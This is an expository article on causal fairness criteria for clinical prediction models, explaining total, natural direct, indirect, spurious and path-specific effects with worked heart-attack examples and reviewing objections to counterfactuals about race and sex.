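# Direct, indirect and total causal effects as fairness criteria for clinical prediction models

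## Why a difference in predicted risk between groups needs a causal explanation

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will develop one within a stated period (a prognostic model). Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, using regression or machine learning, and clinicians then apply it to new patients. FRAX, which predicts bone fractures, and QRISK3, which predicts heart disease and stroke, are among the few models that have had much effect on practice, according to *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026).

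The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. Often a hospital picks a decision threshold, say 10%, and the software flags every patient whose score reaches it. A flag may lead to a blood test, a referral to a cardiologist or a prescription. A patient just under the threshold gets none of these, so a group with lower scores receives this care less often.

Predicted risks often differ between men and women, or between Black and White patients. Path-specific fairness divides such a difference among the causal routes that produce it, chiefly a direct effect of the sensitive attribute (here sex or race) and an indirect effect that runs through other variables. The two add up to the total effect. Clinicians, patients and developers can then ask whether a model should use each route.

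Take a model that flags men for heart attack more often than women. At least five things could lie behind the gap:

- The model takes sex as an input and adds something to every man's score.
- Men and women describe their symptoms differently, or clinicians write them down differently, and the model relies on the written record.
- The men in the records are older than the women.
- Men really do have more heart attacks.
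- Clinicians missed heart attacks in women, and the model learned from the diagnoses they made.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and they call for different responses. If men really have more heart attacks, lowering their scores would deny some of them treatment they need. But if clinicians missed heart attacks in women, keeping the scores as they are would leave women's risk underestimated.

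Deleting sex from a model's inputs does little to resolve a difference in predicted risk, because other entries in the record carry much of the same information. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) make this point about race, which correlates with postcode and income, in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*. Leaving sex out can also do harm. The MELD score, which ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant, relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, but the score applies the same standard to both sexes, so it tends to underrate women's kidney disease and lower their chance of a transplant.

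### What group fairness measures leave open

Researchers usually check a model with group fairness measures, which compare its predictions across groups. X denotes the sensitive attribute, with values x0 and x1, Y the outcome and Ŷ the prediction. Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x1). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which holds when the model flags patients who have the outcome at the same rate in each group, and likewise patients who do not. Calibration within groups holds when the predicted risk matches the observed frequency of the outcome in each group. For example, among patients with a score of 20%, one in five has the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

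Some invented numbers show how these come apart.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded heart attacks | 100 | 50 |
| Flags among patients with a recorded heart attack | 80 | 40 |
| Flags among the rest | 90 | 95 |
| All flags | 170 | 135 |

Demographic parity fails because the model flags 17% of men and 13.5% of women. Equalized odds holds because, in both groups, the model flags 80% of patients with a recorded heart attack and 10% of the others. The rough form of calibration that applies to a yes-or-no flag fails because 47% of flagged men have a recorded heart attack, compared with 30% of flagged women. Whenever the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration.

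The table is consistent with women really having half as many heart attacks as men. It is equally consistent with women having 100 heart attacks, 50 of which clinicians missed because the symptoms were atypical, and with those same symptoms keeping the model's scores low. If the model flags the missed cases at the same 10% rate as other women without a diagnosis, it catches 45 of the women's 100 heart attacks and 80 of the men's, but still satisfies equalized odds when measured against recorded diagnoses. An age difference between the men and the women could also produce the table.

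Hardt and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of outcome, attribute and prediction, and they constructed two scenarios that intuitively differ in fairness but that no oblivious measure can tell apart. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned the example into a theorem. They proved that, even with all the input features, no criterion computed from the observed distribution can in general determine whether the attribute affects the prediction by an unjustified route. Their proof relies on a coincidence in which influences cancel exactly, so that part of the causal structure can't be seen in the data. They argue that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors, but the problem of missed heart attacks doesn't depend on them, because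 the missed cases were never recorded.

Even the choice of group measure depends on how the data arose. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy across groups only where the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference, and comparing flag rates where the records may reflect inequities. But Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) object in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* that demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates, would rule out a perfect predictor whenever the condition is more common in one group.

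Clinical studies report few fairness measures other than group measures. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, reviewed 467 papers and found group measures in 435 (93.1%). Only 14 reported calibration, and seven used a counterfactual measure, which tests whether the prediction would change if the same patient had a different attribute. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, found group measures in all 35 studies they reviewed and counterfactual measures in none, though their search stopped at November 2022. Matos and colleagues catalogue 63 measures, 61 of them for groups, but they excluded causal notions that require counterfactual predictions, so their count can't be used to judge how rare those are.

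Most developers of prominent models may not have measured fairness at all. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. They found that none evaluated a fairness metric, although 33 used sex as a predictor.

### Causal graphs and potential outcomes

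To tell the five explanations apart, we need assumptions about which variables influence which others. A causal graph is a diagram of those assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from sex to cholesterol, for example, means that sex influences cholesterol.

For the heart-attack model, an arrow runs directly from sex to the score if sex is an input. Sex also affects the score through the recorded symptoms. These symptoms are a mediator, a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the prediction. Cholesterol and blood pressure may also be mediators, and if so, part of any true difference in incidence would arise through them.

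Sex does not affect a person's age, but if the men in the records happen to be older than the women, sex and age are associated in the data. Because age also raises the score, it is a confounder, meaning a variable that is associated with the attribute without being caused by it and that influences the outcome or the prediction. A gap in predicted risk due to age alone exists in the data, but it is spurious as evidence about the effect of sex.

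Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the arrows in the causal graph, not on the data alone. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, illustrate this with severity of illness, treatment and survival. If severity determines the treatment, treatment is a mediator between severity and survival. If treatment influences both severity and survival, it is a confounder, and an analyst has to adjust for it before interpreting the link between severity and survival as causal.

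The remaining idea is the potential outcome, the value that a variable would take for a given patient under a stated condition. Suppose a woman of 58 has a score of 6%. Her potential outcome under the other value of the attribute is the score she would have received as a man, with the symptoms, cholesterol and blood pressure she would then have had, and still aged 58. Write Ŷ(x0) for her score as a woman and Ŷ(x1) for her score as a man. Nobody ever observes both, so estimating the missing one always depends on the graph and on further assumptions about the strength of its arrows. (Whether "the same patient as a man" picks out anything definite is a dispute in its own right.)

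### Counterfactual fairness and its cost

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a criterion directly on potential outcomes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every patient, the distribution of predictions is the same in the actual world and in a world where that patient's attribute had been different. With W for the mediators and Z for the confounders, the condition for a patient with attribute x0 is

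P(Ŷ(x0) = y | X = x0, W = w, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(x1) = y | X = x0, W = w, Z = z)

for every value y, and likewise for patients with x1. Checking it takes three steps. The analyst infers from the woman's record the background factors that sex did not cause, then sets her sex to male in the equations of the causal model, and then recomputes everything downstream, ending with the score. Since the mediators move too, the criterion rules out influence by every route from sex to the score.

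The condition applies to individuals because, as Kusner and colleagues note, equality on average would permit a model that discriminates strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

A model may need to use the protected attribute to be counterfactually fair. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer who sets prices by car colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, an insurer who uses both colour and race in effect recovers aggressiveness, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair.

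When there is a confounder, a model can be counterfactually fair and still predict different risks for different groups. For example, a model that uses only age is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, yet it flags more men if the men in the records are older. Kilbertus and colleagues make the general point that an attribute and a prediction can be statistically dependent with no causal path from the attribute to the prediction. Some doubt that the causal apparatus adds anything. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair, but confounding breaks this equivalence. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024),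 stresses that a counterfactually fair predictor uses all of a person's counterfactual scenarios as well as the observed characteristics.

Clinical studies sometimes use the term "counterfactual fairness" for a weaker check. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a study of an emergency-department model, cites Kusner's definition and requires predictions to stay the same however the patient is classified by sex, race, ethnicity or insurance. If an analyst changes only the classification and leaves the symptoms and test results unchanged, the check measures the direct effect of sex on the score but misses any effect through mediators.

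A more serious problem with the full criterion is that it leaves little to predict with. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or through others. Kusner and colleagues concede that in many problems "there will be few, if any" such variables among those observed. When they predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, they judged that race and sex affected both the entrance-exam scores and the earlier grades, which left no variables in the data that met this condition.

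Kusner and colleagues had to use quantities that nobody had measured. One version of their model assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all features and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.929 for the model with hidden knowledge and 0.918 for the one with leftover scores, a modest loss of accuracy of about 5 or 6% compared with using all features. The assumptions are a bigger problem, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues say that even experiments on every variable could not in general identify the right one.

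The problem is, if anything, worse with medical records. Pfohl and colleagues applied counterfactual fairness to models that predict death in hospital and long stays from hospital data. They assumed a causal graph in which the sensitive attribute influences both the outcome and the entire record (diagnoses, procedures, medication orders, laboratory results and notes). On that graph, no observed entry can safely be used without adjustment. They used a neural network to infer hidden background factors, but offered no formal guarantee that it recovers the right causal effects.

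They also changed the criterion. The original requires the same prediction for a patient and her counterfactual twin even when only one of them would have the heart attack, which conflicts with the model's purpose of predicting heart attacks. Their version requires equal predictions only when the two outcomes agree. This allows for true differences in risk, but the criterion now depends on the outcomes, so any error in the diagnoses affects it too.

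Another option is to distinguish between causal paths. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific variants of their criterion that would again allow some variables influenced by the protected attribute. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate after adjustment for department. Kilbertus and colleagues call department a "resolving variable", meaning that sex influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Whether that influence is acceptable can't be calculated and has to be decided by a judgement about admissions.

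Someone judging the heart-attack model might likewise accept the path through blood pressure and reject the path through how clinicians record women's symptoms. Kilbertus and colleagues thought that judging every path separately would be more comprehensive but "tedious in practice", and preferred to label whole variables. In medicine these labels can be too coarse, since a symptom score may reflect both the disease and the note-taking. Labels also don't show how much each path contributes. A hospital would want to know how much of the 3.5-percentage-point gap in flags between men and women runs through the mediators and how much comes from sex as an input. It would first have to remove any part of the gap due to age.

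## Defining the total, direct and indirect effects

Comparing each woman's score with the score she would have had as a man mixes the influence of sex as an input with the influence of the recorded symptoms, because her sex and her symptoms both change. To separate the two influences, the analyst needs a potential outcome in which only her sex or only her symptoms change.

As before, x0 stands for women, x1 for men and W for the mediators, here the symptoms on record. Y is the outcome, which can be a diagnosis or the model's output, since the definitions are the same for both. W(x0) denotes the symptoms a patient would have on record as a woman, and W(x1) those the same patient would have on record as a man. Y(x1, W(x0)) is the outcome if the patient were a man but had the recorded symptoms they would have as a woman. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual because it contains another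 potential outcome, W(x0).

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such quantities "cross-world" because no patient is ever in both conditions at once. The idea is less strange for a model's output, since an analyst can change only the sex field in a woman's record and rerun the model. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) offer a physical analogy using smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. If smoke harms health through lung cancer and nicotine acts by other routes, a non-smoker wearing a nicotine patch gets a smoker's nicotine exposure while their lungs remain those of a non-smoker.

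### The three effects and a worked example

Write E[·] for the average over the whole patient population, men and women alike. The effects are:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W(x0))]

The word "natural" means that the mediators take the values they would have under the stated condition, so they can differ from patient to patient. The nested term cancels when we add the last two lines, so TE = NDE + NIE for any model.

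Some invented figures for a heart-attack model show the arithmetic. The only mediator is typical chest pain, and for now nothing confounds the figures.

| | Women (x0) | Men (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with typical chest pain on record | 40% | 60% |
| Flag rate without typical chest pain | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Flag rate with typical chest pain | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each average weights the two flag rates by how common chest pain is:

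- E[Y(x0)] = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.22
- E[Y(x1)] = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.44
- E[Y(x1, W(x0))] = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.36

The nested average, which combines the men's flag rates with the women's symptoms, is 0.36. The effects are therefore TE = 0.44 − 0.22 = 0.22, NDE = 0.36 − 0.22 = 0.14 and NIE = 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08. Out of 100 patients, the model would flag 22 if all were women. Changing only the sex entered into the model would add 14 flags, and also changing the symptoms would add another 8.

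Pearl (2001) gave these effects their general form in *Direct and Indirect Effects* and interpreted them as answers to policy questions. His example is hiring, with men as the baseline. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change if men instead acquired the same qualifications as women. For the heart-attack model, the NDE of 0.14 is the predicted change in the proportion of women flagged if the model handled their records as it handles men's.

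"Direct" only means "not through the listed mediators". Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects Through Regularization*, point out that the direct effect includes any effect that runs through variables the analyst left out. If the hospital had omitted chest pain from its graph, the whole 0.22 would have counted as direct. This matters when Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, interpret the NDE as a direct source of discrimination and the NIE as the wider bias of the healthcare system accumulated in a patient's record. If Y is a diagnosis, the direct effect also includes any unmeasured biological difference, and the indirect effect includes real differences in disease.

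The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots. The total effect could be close to zero even though the pill affects clotting through both routes. In Kusner's car-insurance example, the race term also cancels the effect of car colour, so the total effect is zero. A predictor can therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness even when race has a direct effect on its output.

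### Controlled direct effects

There is a simpler way to define a direct effect, which is to give every patient the same value of the mediator. The controlled direct effect at the value w is

CDE(w) = E[Y(x1, w)] − E[Y(x0, w)].

In the example, the controlled direct effect is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 if nobody has typical chest pain and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 if everybody does. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the average of these two values, weighted by the proportions of women without and with typical chest pain: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.14.

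Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. A controlled effect suits a policy that would fix the mediator, such as giving every patient the same dose of aspirin. It is also easier to estimate, since an experiment could randomise both the treatment and the aspirin. But a drug company can't use it to learn whether a drug that causes headaches would still work if the headaches went away, because patients would go on taking different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. A hospital that wants to explain an existing gap has a similar problem, because its patients' symptoms vary and no policy will give everyone the same ones.

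The controlled approach also doesn't define an indirect effect. Fixing chest pain blocks the path through chest pain, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct arrow from sex to the flag. Subtracting the controlled direct effect (CDE) from the total effect doesn't reliably give an indirect effect either. Suppose 50% of both men and women had typical chest pain, with the flag rates as before. The total effect would be 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the CDE without chest pain would still be 0.10. The difference of 0.05 can't be an indirect effect, because sex would have no effect on chest pain.

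### Why the baseline group matters

So far women have been the baseline. With men as the baseline, the nested average is E[Y(x0, W(x1))], which combines women's flag rates with men's symptoms: 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.28. Changing the sex entered into the model from male to female lowers the flag rate from 0.44 to 0.28, a direct effect of size 0.16. Also changing the symptoms from men's to women's lowers it from 0.28 to 0.22, an indirect effect of size 0.06. The total is still 0.22, but it splits into 0.16 and 0.06 instead of 0.14 and 0.08.

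The reason is an interaction. Chest pain adds 0.30 to a woman's flag rate and 0.40 to a man's. If we code men as X = 1 and chest pain as W = 1, the flag rate is

0.10 + 0.10·X + 0.30·W + 0.10·X·W.

The last term applies only to men with chest pain. Since chest pain is 20 percentage points more common in men, 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of the total effect requires changing both the sex field and the symptoms. This 0.02 counts as indirect with women as the baseline, because it appears only when the symptoms change, but as direct with men as the baseline, because it disappears as soon as the sex field changes.

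Without an interaction, the direct and indirect effects are the same whichever group comes first. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use a linear example in which W = βX plus noise and Y = αX + γW plus noise, so the direct effect is α and the indirect effect is βγ. Few clinical models are this simple. Even a logistic regression with no product terms has interactions on the probability scale, because the same change in log-odds shifts a 50% risk much more than a 2% risk.

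In one of Pearl's examples, the split between direct and indirect effects depends entirely on whether we start from no treatment or from treatment. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin does nothing on its own. If we start from no treatment, adding the drug without the aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero and the whole recovery counts as indirect. If we start from treatment, taking away the drug but leaving the aspirin undoes the whole recovery, so all of it counts as direct.

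Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that the direct and indirect effects each describe what happens when a particular change travels along some paths and not others. They do not divide the total effect into independent contributions from two paths. A change from Black to White has different effects from a change from White to Black, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous. In the chest-pain example, an analyst could correctly report that symptoms account for either 36% of the total effect (0.08 of 0.22) or 27% (0.06 of 0.22).

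The effects are still useful if the baseline is stated. A hospital worried that it overlooks women would naturally use women as the baseline, since it wants to know how their flags would change under a different model. If it worried about unnecessary tests for men, it would use men. An analyst with no such question can report both splits, or list the interaction separately: 0.14 direct, 0.06 indirect and 0.02 that requires both.

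### Conflicting signs in the literature

Authors also disagree about which quantity to call the natural indirect effect. Pearl keeps the attribute at x0 and sets the mediators to the values they would take under x1, so his indirect effect is E[Y(x0, W(x1))] − E[Y(x0)], or 0.06 in the example. Adding this to the NDE of 0.14 does not give the total effect. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects of the same change do sum to the total, because reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect.

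Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) adopt the reverse change in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, on which much of the clinical work relies. They define the indirect effect as E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x1)], which is −0.08 here, so in their notation TE = NDE − NIE. A reader who expects a sum could take the negative value to mean that men's symptoms lower the number of flags, when they raise it. Kashyap and colleagues use the same sign convention.

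| Source | Natural indirect effect | Value in the example | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W(x0))] | 0.08 | NDE + NIE |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x1)] | −0.08 | NDE − NIE |
| Pearl | E[Y(x0, W(x1))] − E[Y(x0)] | 0.06 | NDE + NIE in linear models |

From here on, NIE is defined as in the first row, and effects from papers that use the opposite sign appear with the sign switched. A positive NIE therefore means that moving the mediators from their x0 values to their x1 values raises the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also follow this convention.

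Specialists also make mistakes here. Di Stefano and colleagues define an indirect effect that should be added to the direct effect, but then copy Pearl's formula, which has a minus sign. For the chest-pain figures, this gives a total effect of 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.06 instead of the correct 0.22.

### The spurious effect and the observed gap

The total effect compares two imagined worlds with the same patients, so the age mix is the same in both. The observed gap compares the actual men with the actual women, who may differ in age. The difference between the two comparisons is the spurious effect. In the form that Kashyap and colleagues use,

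SE = (E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y(x1)]) − (E[Y | X = x0] − E[Y(x0)]).

Each bracket compares a group's observed average with the average if everyone in the population belonged to that group. Rearranging the terms splits the observed gap into three parts:

E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y | X = x0] = NDE + NIE + SE.

We now add age to the example. Half of all patients are over 65, and there are as many men as women, but 60% of the men and 40% of the women are over 65. Being over 65 adds 0.10 to anyone's flag rate and does not affect chest pain. The rates in the earlier table are now averages over the population's age mix. The men in the records are more likely to be over 65 than the population as a whole, so the model flags 0.44 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.45 of them. The women are less likely to be over 65, so the model flags 0.22 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.21 of them.

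The observed gap of 0.24 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.14, an indirect effect of 0.08 and a spurious component of 0.02. Deleting sex from the inputs and correcting how clinicians record symptoms would not remove the spurious component.

The spurious part can also hide an effect. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical automated system that decides which teachers a school should fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes started at a low or a high level, so the observed gap is zero. But school location affects both the pupils' level and the system's decisions. If every teacher had a low-level class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-level class. The total effect is therefore about 8.6 percentage points, and a spurious effect of −8.6 points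 cancels it. The system fires teachers of low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods at the highest rate, but there are too few of them to noticeably raise the overall rate.

The sign here also depends on the paper. Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the observed average from the interventional one in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, but do the reverse in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*.

### Zero on average

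A natural direct effect is an average over the population, so it can be zero even when the attribute directly affects many people. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives the example of a fictional startup where being male raises a younger applicant's chance of a job by 20 percentage points and lowers an older applicant's chance by the same amount. Half of the applicants are young, so the two effects cancel and the natural direct effect is zero.

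Plečko and Bareinboim respond by computing effects within groups. The women who apply to this startup tend to be younger. The direct effect of being a man is 3.6 percentage points when averaged over the women alone, which reveals the discrimination, and the full 20 points when averaged over younger applicants alone. Plečko and Bareinboim show that averaging over a narrower group can detect effects that a population average misses, but it leaves the analyst with fewer records.

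If the NDE differs from zero and the causal graph is right, the attribute directly affects someone's outcome. If the NDE is zero, there may be no direct effects, or there may be several that offset one another. Weinberger also asks whether discrimination lies in the path itself or in the effect along it, a question he thinks others have neglected. Someone who thinks it lies in the path would condemn the startup whatever the average effect, while a regulator who sets a limit on the NDE would let it pass.

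### Effects along chosen routes

One indirect effect can combine routes that a hospital would want to judge separately. Suppose that sex affects whether a patient has typical chest pain on record (W1), and that both sex and chest pain affect whether a clinician orders a troponin test, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle (W2). The model uses all three. Sex then has four routes to the flag:

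- directly
- through chest pain only
- through the test order only
- through chest pain and then the test order

The hospital might object most to the route that passes only through the test order, because it means that clinicians treat men and women with the same symptoms differently.

In Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect, a change from x0 to x1 passes only along the arrows in the causal graph that make up the chosen paths. Along every other arrow, the receiving variable gets the value that its cause would have had under x0. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the average outcome. The definition works with arrows rather than whole variables because a variable such as chest pain may need to transmit the change along one arrow but not another.

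For the route through the test order only, the effect is

E[Y(x0, W1(x0), W2(x1, W1(x0)))] − E[Y(x0)].

Nabi and Shpitser give a formula of this form for a graph with two mediators. In the first term, the patient's recorded chest pain is what it would be if the patient were a woman. The clinician decides about the test as he would for a man with the same record. The model then receives the result and scores the patient as a woman.

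The NDE is the simplest case, with only the arrow from X to Y switched from x0 to x1. The indirect effect has two versions, because the arrows outside the chosen paths can be held at x0 or x1. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the effect "pure" if they are held at x0 and "total" if they are held at x1. In the chest-pain example, the pure indirect effect is 0.06 and the "total" one is 0.08. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of X on Y, 0.22, only if one is "pure" and the other "total", as in 0.14 + 0.08 or 0.16 + 0.06.

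With two ordered mediators, the total effect has four routes. One way to divide it among them is to switch the routes one at a time and record the change at each step, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) does. The changes always add up to the total effect, but there are 24 possible orders, and if the routes interact, the size of each change can depend on the order. Some steps also require the first mediator to behave as though the attribute had both values at once, so data generally cannot determine the changes at those steps without stronger assumptions.

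Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this kind in intensive care. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, and there is evidence of racial bias in its readings. The researchers want to measure how much these discrepancies affect the use and duration of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Race may also affect ventilation through other measurements taken after admission. A single indirect effect would combine those pathways with the one through the oximeter readings, so the researchers use a causal graph with two mediators.

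### From mediation analysis to fairness

Epidemiologists had the concept of natural effects before anyone applied it to algorithms. Robins and Greenland described these effects for nonlinear models in 1992, and Pearl connected them to causal graphs in 2001. As an example involving discrimination, Pearl quoted an American court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same". This is close to a definition of the natural direct effect, where "everything else" refers to the mediators.

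Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine the effect along a chosen set of causal paths. Their example was AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, which patients then treat with antibiotics and painkillers. The drug's effect on survival if it had no side effects is a natural direct effect. Studying how AZT and the antibiotics interact requires blocking only the arrow from antibiotics to survival, which takes the more general definition of a path-specific effect.

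Zhang, Wu and Wu brought path-specific effects into algorithmic fairness in 2017. As Carey and Wu describe it, their criterion requires the attribute to have no effect on the decision along a chosen set of paths. The set contains only the arrow from the attribute to the decision for direct discrimination, and the paths through "redlining attributes", variables that a decision-maker has no legal justification for using, for indirect discrimination.

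Nabi and Shpitser proposed a similar definition in 2018, treating discrimination as an effect of the attribute along "disallowed" causal pathways. In their method, the analyst sets a tolerated range for that effect, which can be zero, and trains the model to stay within it. They objected that the earlier work applied an ad hoc repair when the data could not determine the effect. They argued that in areas such as predicting reoffending, it is better to admit failure and wait for a better method than to make a faulty correction that preserves the discrimination.

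In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019, preprint 2018), Chiappa built on Kusner's counterfactual fairness but argued that it goes too far because it treats the attribute's entire effect as a problem. Her criterion compares a person's prediction with the one they would have received had the attribute differed along the unfair paths only. It applies to each individual, whereas Nabi and Shpitser limit an average effect. A model like the fictional startup's would pass a test of the average direct effect but fail Chiappa's.

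Neither definition determines which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser leave that judgment to people who know the field. They give the example of a physical fitness test that men pass more often than women. Requiring the test may be reasonable when hiring a construction worker and discriminatory when hiring an accountant, although the causal graph is the same for both jobs.

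## Saying what it means to change a patient's race or sex

The total, direct and indirect effects all compare a patient with the same patient if their race or sex had been different. This comparison is clear enough for a drug, because the doctor could have given a placebo instead. But nobody can assign a patient a race, and critics doubt that "the same patient, but White" describes a particular person. If they are right, Y(x1) and Y(x1, W(x0)) have no definite value, and collecting more data would not change that.

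### The objection

Statisticians raised the problem first. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who helped develop the potential-outcomes framework, held that there is "no causation without manipulation". A cause has to be something that a patient could have received or not received, and race does not meet that condition. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains a second difficulty, with timing, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. A person has a race from birth, so their schooling, income and health come later, and an analyst who holds these constant removes part of the effect of race.

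The main problem with an experiment that changes a person's race is that it is unclear what the experiment would be, more than that no one could run it. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everyone understands what that experiment would involve. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that with race there are too many candidate experiments. One could change a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects.

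Kohler-Hausmann's own, more fundamental objection is that race is a social status, which slavery, segregation and immigration law built up over centuries, and that skin colour merely signals it. On this view, differences in housing, schooling and medical care are part of what it is to be Black in the United States. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions and language.

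Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same objection to causal graphs. Direct and indirect effects require modularity, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley admissions example, department choice depends on sex, D = f(S), and admission depends on both, A = g(S, D). To get the natural direct effect, the analyst changes S in the second equation but keeps its original value in the first. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so S can't be changed in one equation and not the other.

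The objection is stronger for some mediators than for others. One can argue that living in a poor, segregated neighbourhood is part of being Black in the United States, but it is much harder to argue that a potassium level is. A diabetes model whose mediators include neighbourhood income is therefore more open to the objection than one whose mediators are all laboratory results.

Someone who accepts that race and the mediators are separate still has to decide what the mediators would have been if the patient's race were different. Lily Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) gives an example from hiring. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His White counterpart could have the same 3.7, or 3.9 after an adjustment for the racial gap at that school, or 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby after an adjustment for the national gap. Hu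 sees nothing in the causal facts that favours any one of these. A hospital would face the same choice over a patient's blood pressure, and an analyst who uses only that hospital's records has in effect chosen to adjust for the local gap.

### Changing what a clinician perceives

The most widely accepted reply is to study the decision-maker instead of the person being judged. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the treatment is the decision-maker's perception of someone's race. Nobody's race has to change, and whatever happened before the decision-maker perceived it counts as background. In medicine, researchers can show clinicians fictitious patients, assign each patient's race at random, and compare the diagnoses or treatments. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* lists this design among the interventions that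 others have described as well defined. Kashyap and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on sex, in which clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, in men than in women with identical symptoms.

If D is the perceived race and V is everything else in the file, the effect is

E[Y(D = b, V = v) − Y(D = w, V = v)],

where b and w stand for Black and White. For a single file v, this is a controlled direct effect. Averaged over the files of real patients, it has the form of a natural direct effect, but of perceived race.

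The matching indirect effect covers only what happens after the clinician perceives the patient's race, such as which tests the clinician orders. It leaves out how race affected the patient's health before the appointment. Weinberger makes this point about employment, where an employer's perception of an applicant's race can explain a rejection but not why the applicant has fewer qualifications. Greiner and Rubin accept that their approach excuses the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events.

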